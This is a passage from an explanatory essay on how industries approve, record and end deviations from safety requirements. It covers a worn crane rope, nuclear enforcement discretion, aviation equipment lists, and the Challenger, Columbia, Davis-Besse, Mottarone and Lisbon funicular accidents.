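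According to course material from Virtual Virginia, airport operators have a similar power but must report its use in writing within 14 days, even if no one asks for a report.

The pilot's power does not cover an aircraft that fails inspection on the ground. To fly it to a repair shop, the owner needs a special flight permit. According to CustomsMobile's *Issue of special flight permits*, the application must describe the route, the crew, the requirements the aircraft does not meet and any restrictions needed for safety. An FAA inspector may examine the aircraft or require a mechanic to do so, according to *Plane Sense Chapter 7. Special Flight Permits* (2012). Most of these flights are not emergencies. *Flying*, an aviation magazine, suggests that the most common reason for a permit is a lapsed annual inspection.

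One purpose listed in the eCFR's *Special flight permits*, moving aircraft away from impending danger such as a hurricane, comes closer to an emergency. Even then, the aircraft must be capable of safe flight. The rule for pilots in the air has no such condition, which makes sense because a pilot already flying a doubtful aircraft has to land it, whereas a pilot on the ground can leave it behind.

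The SOLAS regulation, as quoted by shipinspection.eu, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else to "prevent or restrict" a decision that a ship's master judges necessary for safety. In the storm, the company therefore could not use its 75 per cent limit to stop the master from putting out the old line. The regulation also protects a master who refuses to use a worn line that the company wants to keep, which may be the more common disagreement. Unlike the American rules for operators and pilots, however, its wording does not release the master from safety regulations.

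**Notices of enforcement discretion** are for nuclear plants that have hours or days to act. The company explains the problem to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by telephone and must keep obeying its licence while the agency decides. If time runs out before the NRC answers, the company must comply, even if that means shutting down the plant. The NRC will not grant a notice for "operational expediency" or to let a plant exceed a safety limit.

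The NRC also looks at how much the exception adds to the chance of damage to the reactor core:

added chance = (yearly frequency with the equipment out − normal yearly frequency) × length of the exception in years

As a guide, the added chance of core damage should be no more than 5 in 10 million. Suppose a failed pump raises the frequency of core damage by 5 in 100,000 a year. The added chance is about 4.1 in 10 million over three days, but about 6.8 in 10 million over five days, which exceeds the guide. A company that wants more than 72 hours must explain why it can't get an emergency licence amendment in that time, and the NRC expects requests for more than five days to be rare.

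Severe weather can make the decision more like the ship master's. If a storm has already damaged the electricity grid, shutting down a nuclear plant could cut power to people who badly need it. The NRC then weighs that harm against the radiological danger of keeping the plant running. The company also has a financial interest in keeping it running, so it can't declare the emergency itself. A government body or an independent one, such as a regional power authority, must declare it, and the company must give the NRC the responsible official's name and telephone number.

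### Do emergency powers invite abuse?

One objection to allowing exceptions in an emergency is that anyone who wants to break a limit can claim there is one, and nobody has time to check. A company can also create real emergencies through neglect. If it never replaces its mooring lines, its ships will have only worn lines in every storm, and each master will be right to use them.

The nuclear rule offers fairly good protection against false claims of an emergency. A second person will often have to approve the action, the NRC hears about it within an hour, and investigators can check whether the rule's conditions were met. But the NRC said in 1982 that it would take enforcement action only if the departure was unreasonable in the circumstances, and it admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on which situations qualified. The protection therefore depends heavily on how thorough the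 later review is.

Under a harsher standard, an operator who expects punishment for any mistake may follow a limit even when doing so makes the accident worse. The NRC proposed the rule partly because companies had been reluctant to violate their licence conditions even when an emergency required it.

Pilots face fewer formal checks. The *Legal Briefing* from AOPA, an American pilots' association, notes that a pilot must file a written report only if there was an in-flight emergency, the pilot departed from the rules, and the FAA asks for the report. This is tolerable because the pilot is on board and will suffer from a reckless decision. A manager ashore who orders a crew to use a worn line has no such incentive to be careful. The ship's master has a weaker incentive than the pilot, because the deck crew face most of the danger if the line breaks and snaps back.

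Governments can misuse emergency powers as well. A separate paragraph in the eCFR lets nuclear plants depart from their licences to meet national security objectives. Plant staff can't invoke it alone, because an act of Congress or a presidential order must establish the emergency. But the departure need not protect public safety, and it doesn't require a senior operator's approval, as a departure made for safety does.

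Neglect is harder to deal with, because refusing permission may hurt people who did nothing wrong. The NRC grants a notice of enforcement discretion only if the company could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and it may refuse if the same problem comes back. It can be this strict because a plant that doesn't get a notice can normally shut down safely. Section 50.54(x) rightly has no condition about fault, since the public needs protection whoever caused the emergency. Similarly, the master should be free to use the old line during the storm, and the regulator should ask the company afterwards why the ship had no better one.

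There is little evidence on how often people abuse these powers. In slides from 2012 in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, one critic accuses the NRC of accepting violations at nuclear plants without formal analysis, but does not include notices of enforcement discretion in this criticism because they follow a formal process. If that is right, violations that regulators quietly tolerate deserve more suspicion than exceptions that a company must request, justify and end by a set time.

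## Approving, recording and ending a deviation

When there is time for the ordinary process, an assessment that supports the lift is only a recommendation. Someone with the power to refuse has to approve the lift, the crew has to know the conditions, and the rope has to come off when the permission ends. In the version of the crane case where the magnetic trace is clear and the gas pipes are empty, the team has recommended the lift.

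### Who approves

Under NOPSEMA's typical arrangement, anyone who works on the platform can ask for an operational risk assessment (ORA), but the installation manager or operations management gives approval. NOPSEMA wants each company to state how high the risk or how critical the equipment must be before approval passes from the platform to a manager onshore. Senior managers can see the deviations on other platforms and can spend money to make a deviation unnecessary, for example by chartering a boat to bring the new rope sooner. But they know less about the rope and depend on the summary they are given.

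The level of approval should depend on the accident that could happen without compensating measures. With the pipes empty and the area clear, a dropped container would only damage equipment. If that lower rating decided the matter, the installation manager could approve the lift alone. But the rating is low only because of the measures, and the approver's main job is to question whether they will work. The crane's operator might therefore use a scale like this:

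| Worst accident without compensating measures | Who must agree | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to equipment | Installation manager | 30 days |
| One death | Operations manager and technical authority | 7 days |
| Several deaths | Operations director and technical authority | 3 days |

The container could kill two riggers and start a fire, so the request goes to the operations director.

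The US Navy classifies departures from a ship's specifications by subject rather than by risk rating. For example, a departure is major if it directly involves the safety of the ship or crew, or if a major repair has failed its strength test. The repair officer can approve only minor departures. This system is cruder than a risk rating but harder to manipulate, because a team that could lower a risk rating by arguing that an accident is unlikely can't argue that a failed test was a pass.

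The technical authority should report to someone other than the manager who needs the equipment, such as a chief engineer. If the operations director decides the technical authority's pay and next job, a refusal that stops production for three weeks may harm the technical authority's career. That risk can affect the decision even if the director never threatens anyone.

An engineer who isn't affected by delays may refuse too readily, since few people get blamed for stopping a lift. The best remedy is probably to let the director appeal to someone senior to both of them, with written reasons from each side. That is safer than letting the director overrule the engineer, and closer to NASA's practice of requiring both technical approval and a manager's acceptance of the risk.

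A separate reporting line is not enough if the technical authority reviews their own work. NOPSEMA's typical arrangement does not require different people to lead, review and endorse an assessment. A small company with only one lifting specialist can ask an outside specialist to do the review. NOPSEMA also wants procedures to cover nights and weekends, when the technical authority may be unavailable. If the crane is idle, the lift can wait until morning.

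### When the regulator must agree

A company can relax its own rules, but a regulator normally has to agree before the company departs from a regulation. In Australia, companies approve most deviations on impaired equipment themselves. An impairment that nobody plans to repair soon can require a revised safety case, and so can a series of small increases in risk that are significant in total. An operator with 30 minor deviations might need a revision even if each one was acceptable alone. Companies must also report some failures to NOPSEMA as dangerous occurrences, whoever approves the deviation.

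The crane's new rope is due in three weeks, so a revision is probably unnecessary. If the supplier cancelled the order and the operator wanted to keep using the old rope, the company could no longer decide alone.

### What the record must hold

The record should let someone who has never seen the crane tell whether the permission covers a particular lift. It starts with the rope's identity, because evidence about one rope is no use if the crew has fitted another. The US Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Hoisting and Rigging Manual* (2024), written for a former plutonium production site in Washington State, has a useful list of what to record: the rope's diameter, numbers of strands and wires, lay, grade of steel, core, nominal strength and, if known, purchase order.

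The crane's record might read:

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Component | Hoist rope HR-07: 40 mm, 6×36, steel core, ordinary lay, 1,000 kN when new |
| History | Fitted three years ago; rated 82% last September (38.9 mm, two broken wires) |
| Criterion failed | Combined severity rating of 113% on 2 March, against a limit of 100% |
| Evidence | Clear magnetic trace of the whole working length on 5 March; the weakest of six similar retired ropes kept 80% of its strength |
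| Not known | Why the rope has become thinner |
| Permitted use | One move of the 12-tonne container to the lower deck, at a planned tension of 120 kN, and the return of the empty hook |
| Compensating measures | Empty gas pipes under the route; nobody in the area where the load could fall; cut-out at 130 kN; daylight; gusts below 8 metres per second; lookout at the drum |
| Events that end it early | A fourth broken wire, further loss of diameter, a failed cut-out test, lost radio contact, an overload, or any other use of the crane |
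| Approval | Operations director and technical authority for lifting, by name, on 6 March |
| Expiry | When the empty hook is back, or at sunset on 9 March if that is earlier |
| Replacement | Old rope comes off straight after the lift; new rope due on 23 March |

The history shows that the operator had six months' warning. If someone had ordered a rope in September, when the old one reached 82 per cent, the crane would probably have had a new one by March. The director should ask why nobody ordered one and how many other ropes are in the same state, although the missed order doesn't make the lift more dangerous.

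The record should also include the strength the lift requires. At a factor of safety of 5, the rope needs a breaking strength of 600 kN at the planned tension and 650 kN at the cut-out setting. The team estimates that its breaking strength is still at least 800 kN. If these figures are recorded, anyone who later tests a piece of the rope to breaking can check the estimate.

The entry on permitted use defines "one lift" to prevent disputes. If the crew has to put the container down partway, the permission ends, and they need a new one to pick it up again. This applies even when the container is ten metres from its destination, because something has just gone wrong that the record doesn't cover.

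### While the deviation is open

NOPSEMA wants companies to tell everyone exposed to the risk about the deviation, along with control-room operators and the emergency team, and to keep it visible through every change of shift. The most likely mistake with the crane is that a driver on the next shift sees that management has approved it and uses it for an ordinary lift. The installation manager should keep the crane locked until the crew is ready, put a copy of the record in the cab, and include the deviation in each handover.

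Other work on the platform can also breach the conditions. A technician preparing to restart production might refill the gas pipes the night before the lift. Control room staff need to know that the pipes must stay empty, and someone has to check them again on the morning of the lift, when the competent person re-examines the rope.

A register of all open deviations lets managers see such conflicts. NOPSEMA suggests grouping the entries by type of protection or area of the plant, so that managers offshore and onshore can see where weaknesses overlap. The number of entries says more about the plant's condition alongside their ages. If the number is fairly steady:

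deviations open = new deviations per month × average months each stays open

A platform with 20 open deviations may be adding ten a month and closing each after two months, in which case equipment breaks down often but the crew repairs it fairly quickly. Or it may be adding only two a month and taking ten months to close each one, which means that breakdowns are rare but repairs are slow.

The US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), keeps a public register of approvals called the *Approvals Online Query*. It covers departures from BSEE's regulations, alternative equipment or procedures, and extensions of time. BSEE adds each approval within 15 days. Between 15 June 2020 and mid-February 2025, BSEE listed 27,028 approvals, or nearly 16 a day.

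Not all of the register's 27,028 entries concern dangerous defects on American platforms. Of the 20 most recent entries at that point, 12 were extensions of time, six were alternatives and two were departures. Some concerned late drawings or the calibration of meters used to calculate royalties. Others concerned delays in testing emergency shutdown systems and safety valves. One platform received four extensions on the same day, for casing pressure monitoring, safety valve tests, tests of other safety devices and pollution inspections. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a platform that was shut down or that nobody could reach. The entries don't give one, but a reader can see the four together and ask why they were needed. The register lists only approvals, so it can't show how often BSEE refuses.

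### Expiry and renewal

A deviation needs an expiry date because the people using the component have little reason to reconsider it themselves. NOPSEMA wants the team to set a validity period, reflecting the risk, within which the company must repair the fault. It says that "re-setting the clock", meaning renewing an assessment and moving the repair date, is "generally discouraged".

Renewals are easy to approve because each one looks small. A manager who would refuse a request for 120 days might approve 30 days, then renew the approval three times for 30 days each because nothing has gone wrong. The component is then in use for 120 days, though nobody decided that 120 days was acceptable. It may also have deteriorated over those four months, so the original evidence is weaker than it was at the first approval.

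If bad weather prevented the lift until after 9 March, the delay would be outside the operator's control, and it could reasonably ask for a renewal. It should have to inspect the rope again and apply to someone more senior. The new record should give the number of days since the rope failed inspection, not just since the last approval. If the weather delayed only the delivery of the new rope, the crane could stay locked and no renewal would be necessary.

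### Aviation's fixed time limits

Airlines have a stricter system, in which the regulator sets most of the limits before anything breaks. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order during a flight. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how American operators write and use one. A board of specialists and FAA inspectors develops a master list for each type of aircraft from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which must be at least as strict as the master list, and an FAA inspector approves it.

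Most items fall into one of three categories, which give the airline three, ten or 120 days to repair them, not counting the day the crew records the fault. If a pilot records a three-day fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January. A fourth category has a specific limit for each item, which may be in flights or operating hours instead of days. A limit based on use would suit a rope better than one in days, because fatigue depends on how often the rope bends. The airline's authorization sets conditions for extending a limit once.

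The FAA requires each entry to state specific conditions. It will not approve one that merely says an item "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use". An acceptable entry might allow an aircraft to fly without working distance-measuring equipment if it stays below 24,000 feet. The European aviation safety regulator, EASA, has a similar system. Under its *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), the master list gives each item a repair-time category, and the list's preamble must cover extensions and several faults at once.

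The great advantage of this system is that the people who set the limits are not under pressure from waiting passengers. But it works mainly for equipment that a particular flight can do without, such as de-icing gear when there is no ice or a landing light in daytime. The lists leave out obvious necessities such as wings and engines, and any airworthiness item not on the list has to work. A crane's only hoist rope is more like a wing than a landing light, so aviation's lists are a poor precedent for continuing to use a rope that has failed inspection, though a better one for continuing to operate a platform when a fire pump has failed and there is a spare.

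### Departures in US offshore rules and at Hanford

American offshore companies apply to BSEE for departures case by case. The eCFR's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* defines a departure as approval to follow operating requirements other than those in the regulations. A departure may be necessary to control a well, protect life or "properly develop a lease", and the last of these is partly a commercial purpose.

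The two-sentence rule on departures, 30 CFR 250.142, allows BSEE to approve them and the company to apply in writing to a district manager or regional supervisor. It contains no safety test or time limit, although officials can attach conditions to an approval. The preceding rule, on alternative equipment and procedures, does require the company to show that its proposal is at least as safe as the current requirements. When BSEE orally approves an oral request, the company must normally send a written request within 72 hours.

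For work on wells, a request for a departure from the rules must justify why the departure is necessary, according to CustomsMobile's *May I obtain departures from these requirements*. The offshore wind rules are clearer about safety and contain a good test for any deviation. BOEM, the bureau that leases the seabed, requires a departure to be in writing and to protect people and the environment "to the same degree" as if it had not been approved.

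Under DOE's Hanford manual, when a crane's worn rope reaches a removal criterion, a qualified person may allow its use until the end of the shift. Riggers must replace the rope before the next shift uses the crane. Where standards conflict, users must follow the strictest one, so a stricter rule from the crane's manufacturer would remove this allowance.

| System | Who decides | Time limit | Extension |
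|---|---|---|---|
| Australian offshore assessments | A company manager, after the failure | Set for each case | Generally discouraged |
| US airline equipment lists | The regulator, in advance | 3, 10 or 120 days, or a limit for the item | Under conditions in the airline's authorization |
| US offshore departures | The regulator, on request | None in 30 CFR 250.142 | Not covered in that rule |
| Worn ropes at Hanford | A qualified person, on the day | End of the shift | None |

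The Hanford limit is short and hard to renew, because the rope has to be off before anyone on the next shift can ask for more time. But it doesn't restrict the weight or number of lifts. A crane could make dozens of heavy lifts in one busy shift, which might be more dangerous than the invented crane's single light one. The rule also doesn't require compensating measures. The invented crane's operator couldn't use it anyway, because the shift in which the rope failed inspection ended days ago.

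### Withdrawal

A deviation should need several people's approval, but one person should be able to end it. It ends when the crew finishes the job, the time runs out, or any event listed in the record occurs. It should also end if someone finds that the assessment was wrong, for instance because the container weighs 15 tonnes, not 12.

On tankers, the person in charge of each mooring station looks over the lines after every departure and reports serious deterioration to the master. INTERTANKO gives the master authority to stop using a line without first persuading the company. On the crane, the driver, the competent person, the technical authority and any rigger should be able to stop the lift, but only the original approvers should be able to allow it to resume.

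Someone will occasionally stop a lift for no good reason, and the platform may lose a day. It is reasonable to accept that delay so that a worried rigger doesn't have to argue with a manager while the container is in the air.

If the lift on 7 March goes well, the old rope should still come off that day, even though the new one won't arrive for another two weeks. If it stays on, somebody will probably want to use the crane for another small job, because it has just worked perfectly. Riggers often use an old rope to pull the new one through the sheaves, but they can leave a light line in place to do that.

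### Destroying the rope and learning from it

A rigger who needs a sling may cut a good-looking piece from the old rope in the scrap pile, and nobody can then tell that it came from a rope that failed inspection. DOE forbids making slings from any rope that has come off a crane or hoist. The crane's operator should go further by having riggers paint the old rope, cut it into pieces too short to use, and sign a record that they have done so. DOE's example checklist for changing a rope covers the new rope in detail but has no line for disposing of the old rope, so the operator would need to add that line.

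The new rope then has to qualify for service. At Hanford it needs a test certificate showing its actual breaking strength. An inspector must also check the fastenings and confirm that at least two full turns stay on the drum when the hook is at its lowest. DOE recommends running in the rope by raising and lowering the hoist eight to ten times with 10 to 20 per cent of the rated load. The crane's inspector should then measure the rope's reference diameter. After that, the operator can close the deviation in the register.

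Before the riggers cut up the old rope, they should save the worst stretch, with enough rope on each side for a test laboratory to grip. The team estimated that the rope had at least 800 kN of strength left. If the piece breaks at 880 kN, the estimate was sound. If it breaks at 560 kN, the factor of safety during the lift was only 4.7, and the company should have refused the deviation. The lift would have gone smoothly in either case, so nobody would know whether the estimate was sound without the test.

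NOPSEMA wants companies to investigate incidents connected with an ORA and improve their procedures. A successful lift is not an incident and would not trigger an investigation, so the operator should write the breaking test into the deviation record from the start. One test gives limited evidence about other ropes, but further tests add to it.

The laboratory should also take a piece of the rope apart to find out why it had become thinner, which the team did not know when it approved the lift. If the outer wires had worn down, the inspector can look for the same wear on other ropes. If the core was breaking up, the operator should stop allowing deviations when a rope has become thinner for an unknown reason.

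## How deviation approvals go wrong

Few real deviations end with a test of whether the engineers were right. The best-documented failures led to an accident or came close to one. In three well-known cases, NASA and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, knowingly accepted the problem. In two more recent cases, involving a cable car and a funicular, nobody asked for a deviation.

### Challenger and the repeated waiver

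The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. By late 1982, tests had shown that the second ring might not seal if the first failed. NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup and, in March 1983, waived its own requirement for a backup.

Gas eroded an O-ring in a booster joint on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then imposed a launch constraint, which blocks a launch until engineers have solved the problem or given good reasons why it won't recur on that flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, a booster joint leaked and Challenger broke up, killing all seven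 people aboard. The joint that leaked was a different type from the one that led to the constraint, but both relied on two O-rings.

The Rogers Commission gave this history in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). It found that the senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. The same project manager could both impose and lift the constraint. If a second waiver had needed a more senior signature, someone outside the booster project would have had to look at the whole series.

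Engineers had test evidence to support the waivers. They had cut into test rings and found that the rings still sealed with much deeper damage than any flight had caused, and some at NASA called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected the term because nobody had designed the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint. Wire ropes are different because their designers expect wires to break, and the discard criteria allow for it.

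The forecast for the last launch was far colder than for any earlier one. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. This happened partly because the people discussing temperature compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300.

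In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the earlier approvals, which is the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and judged it acceptable, which made the next flight's damage look ordinary. In Vaughan's account, the managers believed they were following the rules and nobody was cheating. Waiving a launch constraint was a formal step with written reasons.

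Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really the use of power by managers who wanted to launch. Vaughan's explanation seems to fit the years of waivers better, while Perrow's seems to fit the final evening, when managers overruled the engineers' objections. A group that has slowly got used to damage needs an outside reviewer, but that reviewer can do little against determined managers unless they have to accept a refusal.

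### Columbia and the waivers nobody reviewed

NASA reviewed the shuttle's critical parts after the Challenger accident, but it went on granting waivers faster than it removed them. Columbia and its crew of seven were lost on 1 February 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003), the shuttle had 4,222 items in the most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 per cent. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

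Some of the waivers were unavoidable because some parts of a spacecraft, such as its wings, can't have a backup. But when three-quarters of the critical items have a waiver, one more attracts little attention. To review each waiver just once a decade, NASA would have needed to complete more than 320 reviews a year, or more than one every working day. An expiry date on each waiver would have exposed the backlog of overdue reviews early, but only if a lapsed waiver stopped a flight.

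The board treated the backlog as a sign of poor monitoring, not as the cause of the accident. Columbia broke up because insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The specification did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance issue to be handled between flights.

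In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers asked for an explanation, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, so two shuttles flew before the question was answered. A rule requiring an answer before the next launch would have prevented this, but it would have delayed the space station programme.

### Davis-Besse and the postponed inspection

In 2001 inspectors at one American nuclear plant found cracks running around some of the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. If a crack went far enough around, the tube could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their lids by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

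NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed with the company that it could run until 16 February. The compensating measures included a lower reactor temperature and extra precautions with the emergency cooling equipment. When workers inspected the lid, they found cracked tubes and a hole where boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the lid's stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was still holding back the reactor's pressure at that spot.

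The agency's inspector general investigated the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) and concluded that the staff had made it largely to spare the company money. The staff had also, in effect, demanded proof of danger before ordering a shutdown, when the company should have had to show that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman disputed the finding about money.

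The staff did have a risk estimate. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that they had put the added frequency of core damage at 5.4 in 100,000 a year. Over the 47 days of the extension, that is about 7 in a million, or 14 times the NRC's present guide for notices of enforcement discretion. The estimate covered the cracked tubes but not the hole, which was the greater danger.

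FirstEnergy had told the NRC that it had inspected the lid at earlier shutdowns, but old boric acid deposits had hidden part of the surface. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the agency. The NRC's best chance of catching the problem was to ask for dated photographs of the whole lid and refuse the extension if any part was not visible in them.

The extension probably did little extra damage, since the hole had been growing for years and a December inspection would have found it nearly as large. There was no accident. But the NRC accepted a risk for seven weeks without understanding it, and its decision would have looked sensible if the lid had turned out to be sound.

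### Mottarone and the blocked brake

On 23 May 2021, the haul rope pulling cabin 3 of Italy's Stresa-Mottarone cable car broke as the cabin reached the top station with 15 passengers. The cabin's brake should have clamped automatically onto the fixed rope that carried it, but staff had fitted metal blocks that held the brake open. The cabin ran backwards, reached about 100 km/h, came off the carrying rope at a pylon and fell. Fourteen people died, and one child survived.

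Cabin 4, on the other side of the same loop, had no blocks that day. Its brake worked, and its five passengers were unhurt. DiGIFeMa, the Italian transport ministry's accident investigation body, published its final report as *Incidente mortale sulla funivia bifune in servizio pubblico Alpino-Mottarone* (2023).

The substandard component was the brake's hydraulic system, which kept losing pressure and made the brake hard to open in the morning. The investigators believe that staff used the blocks to avoid tracing the fault, because repairs would probably have interrupted a service that was only just recovering from the Covid closures. In the surviving video, which starts on 8 May, cabin 3 had its blocks on for all 329 of its runs.

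A rope with a 1 in 110 chance of breaking on each run would still survive 328 runs about one time in 20, so the 328 uneventful runs were weaker evidence than they may have seemed to the staff. They also provided no evidence about the brake, because it had not been needed.

Meanwhile the rope was deteriorating where it entered its metal socket at the cabin. Before the day of the accident, fatigue had damaged 68 per cent of the wires there, measured by area. Samples from 20 and 23 metres away were about as strong as new rope, so a breaking test on either would have been falsely reassuring. Magnetic tests do not work well beside a socket, so the rope's manual called for opening the fitting and looking inside every month. In the daily logs from August 2016 onwards, DiGIFeMa found only one check of that area recorded, as a ticked box in April 2017. A technician told prosecutors of another check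 in November 2020, but the brake-test records from that period do not mention it.

In under eight months, the control system logged 148 times when operators cancelled warnings while the cabins were moving. Staff should have recorded the faults in the daily log but did not. The operations director had signed two pages for monthly checks that had no entries and no signature from the service chief.

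An honest request for a deviation would have failed. The rules required the brake because nobody could rule out a broken haul rope, and the investigators could see no proper use for the blocks with passengers aboard. They also think staff sometimes took the blocks off cabin 4 to hide them from visiting technicians. If so, the staff knew the practice was improper, even if they didn't grasp how dangerous it was. That would make Mottarone a poor example of normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense, in which the people involved think they are following the rules.

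The investigators recommended that a service chief bypass a safety circuit only with the operations director's recorded authorisation, giving the reasons and the permitted conditions. That would help where the director is independent of the problem, but the Mottarone director was one of three men sentenced when the criminal case ended on 18 September 2025, according to Lo Spiffero's *Mottarone, il prezzo della tragedia* (2026). The service chief, who had admitted using the blocks, received four years and five months, the director three years and eleven months, and the head of the operating company three years and ten months. The court cleared two managers from Leitner, the firm with the maintenance contract.

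All three men were sentenced under plea bargains, so no full trial examined who knew what. State auditors have since demanded just over €15 million from them, as Giornale di Brescia's *Mottarone, la Corte dei Conti chiede 15 milioni ai tre imputati* also reports.

A physical check would have been harder to evade than a signature. The safety circuit could not detect the blocks, but someone from outside the team could have counted the blocks in storage each morning and kept the cable car closed if any were missing.

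### Lisbon and the wrong cable

The two cars of Lisbon's Glória funicular balanced each other on a single cable. On 3 September 2025 the cable broke at its attachment to the upper car, which ran downhill and crashed, killing 16 people. The cable failed the specification, but as far as anyone has shown, the operator did not know this, unlike the staff at Mottarone, who knew that the brake could not work.

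GPIAAF, Portugal's air and rail accident investigator, issued a preliminary report that October. According to ECO's *Elevador da Glória. Cabo não estava certificado para o transporte de pessoas* (2025), the investigators found that the cable did not meet the specification of Carris, the city's transport company. It was not certified for carrying people and was unsuitable for use with swivels, which the funicular has at both ends.

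The mistake began in March 2022 with an urgent order of cables for a different lift, Santa Justa. Someone added the funicular cables to the order and sent suppliers the Santa Justa specification with only the diameter changed. Carris could not explain why. Its warehouse accepted the cables that August, and nobody noticed the discrepancies.

The maker's certificate supplied with the cable stated that the cable must not be used with a swivel. Warehouse staff checked the quantity. Carris's engineers might have noticed the warning, but they had taken no part in accepting cables since 2020, according to SOL's *O cabo avisou duas vezes e o fabricante também* (2026).

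A second chance came in December 2022, when workers fitted the first of these cables and noticed that it had a fibre core and was unusually flexible. It stretched so much under the weight of the cars that they had to cut off 4.5 metres, or about 1.6 per cent of its length. Maintenance staff asked the engineers about it informally. According to ECO News' *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report* (2025), the engineers' own specification allowed an alternative cable with a synthetic fibre core, so they assumed that this was the alternative and thought its behaviour normal.

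A written deviation request would probably have caught the error, because whoever filled it in would have needed the certificate to identify the cable and state which limit it failed. An informal question let each side rely on what it assumed the other knew. The cable then ran for 601 days without trouble, which can only have strengthened the assumption. Its replacement, of the same type, broke after 337 days. An unnamed source told SOL that the second cable had also stretched during installation.

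Inspection was a weak safeguard too. The maintenance contractor recorded the checks for the day of the accident as complete, but GPIAAF has evidence that nobody did them during the period recorded. Even a proper check would have missed the break, because workers could see that part of the cable only by dismantling the fitting. Portugal's transport regulator did not supervise the funicular, and only the operator inspected it, according to Lusa's *Lisbon funicular crash due to technical not political causes* (2025).

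GPIAAF said in its preliminary report that it could not tell whether using the wrong type of cable had contributed to the break, and that other factors must have been involved. Investigators are also studying the brakes, which failed to stop the car after the cable broke, and the cable's attachment to the car. They had hoped to finish within a year of the accident, but SOL's *Relatório final sobre acidente do ascensor da Glória só deverá ser conhecido* (2026) reports that they now expect to publish near the end of March 2027. Some of the tests destroy evidence, so investigators have to coordinate them with the criminal inquiry. If they find that a sound cable of the right type would also have broken, the Lisbon case will still show that an acceptance check failed, but not that this failure caused the deaths.

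Carris has accepted the investigators' recommendation not to reopen its funiculars until an outside body has reassessed the cable fixings and brakes, according to RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT*. The BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* reports that Carris has also dismissed its head of maintenance for funiculars and trams. The outside reassessment seems much more likely than the dismissal to prevent a repeat, because the mistake passed through purchasing, the warehouse, maintenance and engineering.

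### What accidents can and cannot show

All five cases came to light because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they show how deviations can fail, but not how often. The reasoning about Challenger's O-rings had the same weakness, because it left out the flights without damage, which made temperature seem unimportant.

Accident records alone cannot establish whether renewing a deviation is a warning sign, because deviations that end safely may be renewed just as often. If managers had renewed nine in ten of the deviations involved in accidents and nine in ten of those that ended safely, renewal would not help to predict accidents. Nobody appears to have published the renewal rate for deviations that ended safely in any industry. BSEE's public register of offshore approvals does not record their outcomes.

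Hindsight also makes the clues look clearer than they were. New cables do stretch a little, and the engineers had a plausible explanation. The stretching looks like an obvious warning now because we know that the cable's replacement broke.

Inspection programmes give a wider view because they include sites where nothing has gone wrong. *Key Programme 3* (2007) describes HSE's inspections of nearly 100 British offshore installations, about 40 per cent of the total, between 2004 and 2007. Performance varied widely, even between platforms belonging to the same company. Companies often did not understand the state of their plant, partly because their systems for recording overdue maintenance and defects were complicated. HSE was also worried that engineers had lost influence in some companies, and that technical authorities spent too much of their time on immediate operational problems.

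These findings suggest that the weaknesses behind the famous accidents are fairly common, and that most sites with them do not have a disaster in any given year, which helps explain how the weaknesses last. HSE targeted its inspections, so the results may be worse than the industry average. The programme also examined maintenance generally and did not follow individual deviations through to their outcomes. The same is true of the later HSE letters that Jamieson and Yasinskiy reviewed, which list only faults.

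After the accident, CATIM, a Portuguese engineering centre, audited Lisbon's funiculars and the Santa Justa lift. Diário de Notícias' *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that Glória, Lavra, Bica and Santa Justa all had cables made to a different standard from the one required. Only the Graça funicular broadly met the safety requirements.

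Four of the five therefore had the wrong type of cable, and one of the four had a fatal accident. The danger varied a great deal among them. CATIM concluded that Lavra was not safe to operate but that Santa Justa's cable connections were secure. Santa Justa also has 12 cables sharing its load. Knowing only that both had failed the specification would not have revealed this difference, which is a good argument for assessing each case instead of treating every failed criterion as equally urgent.

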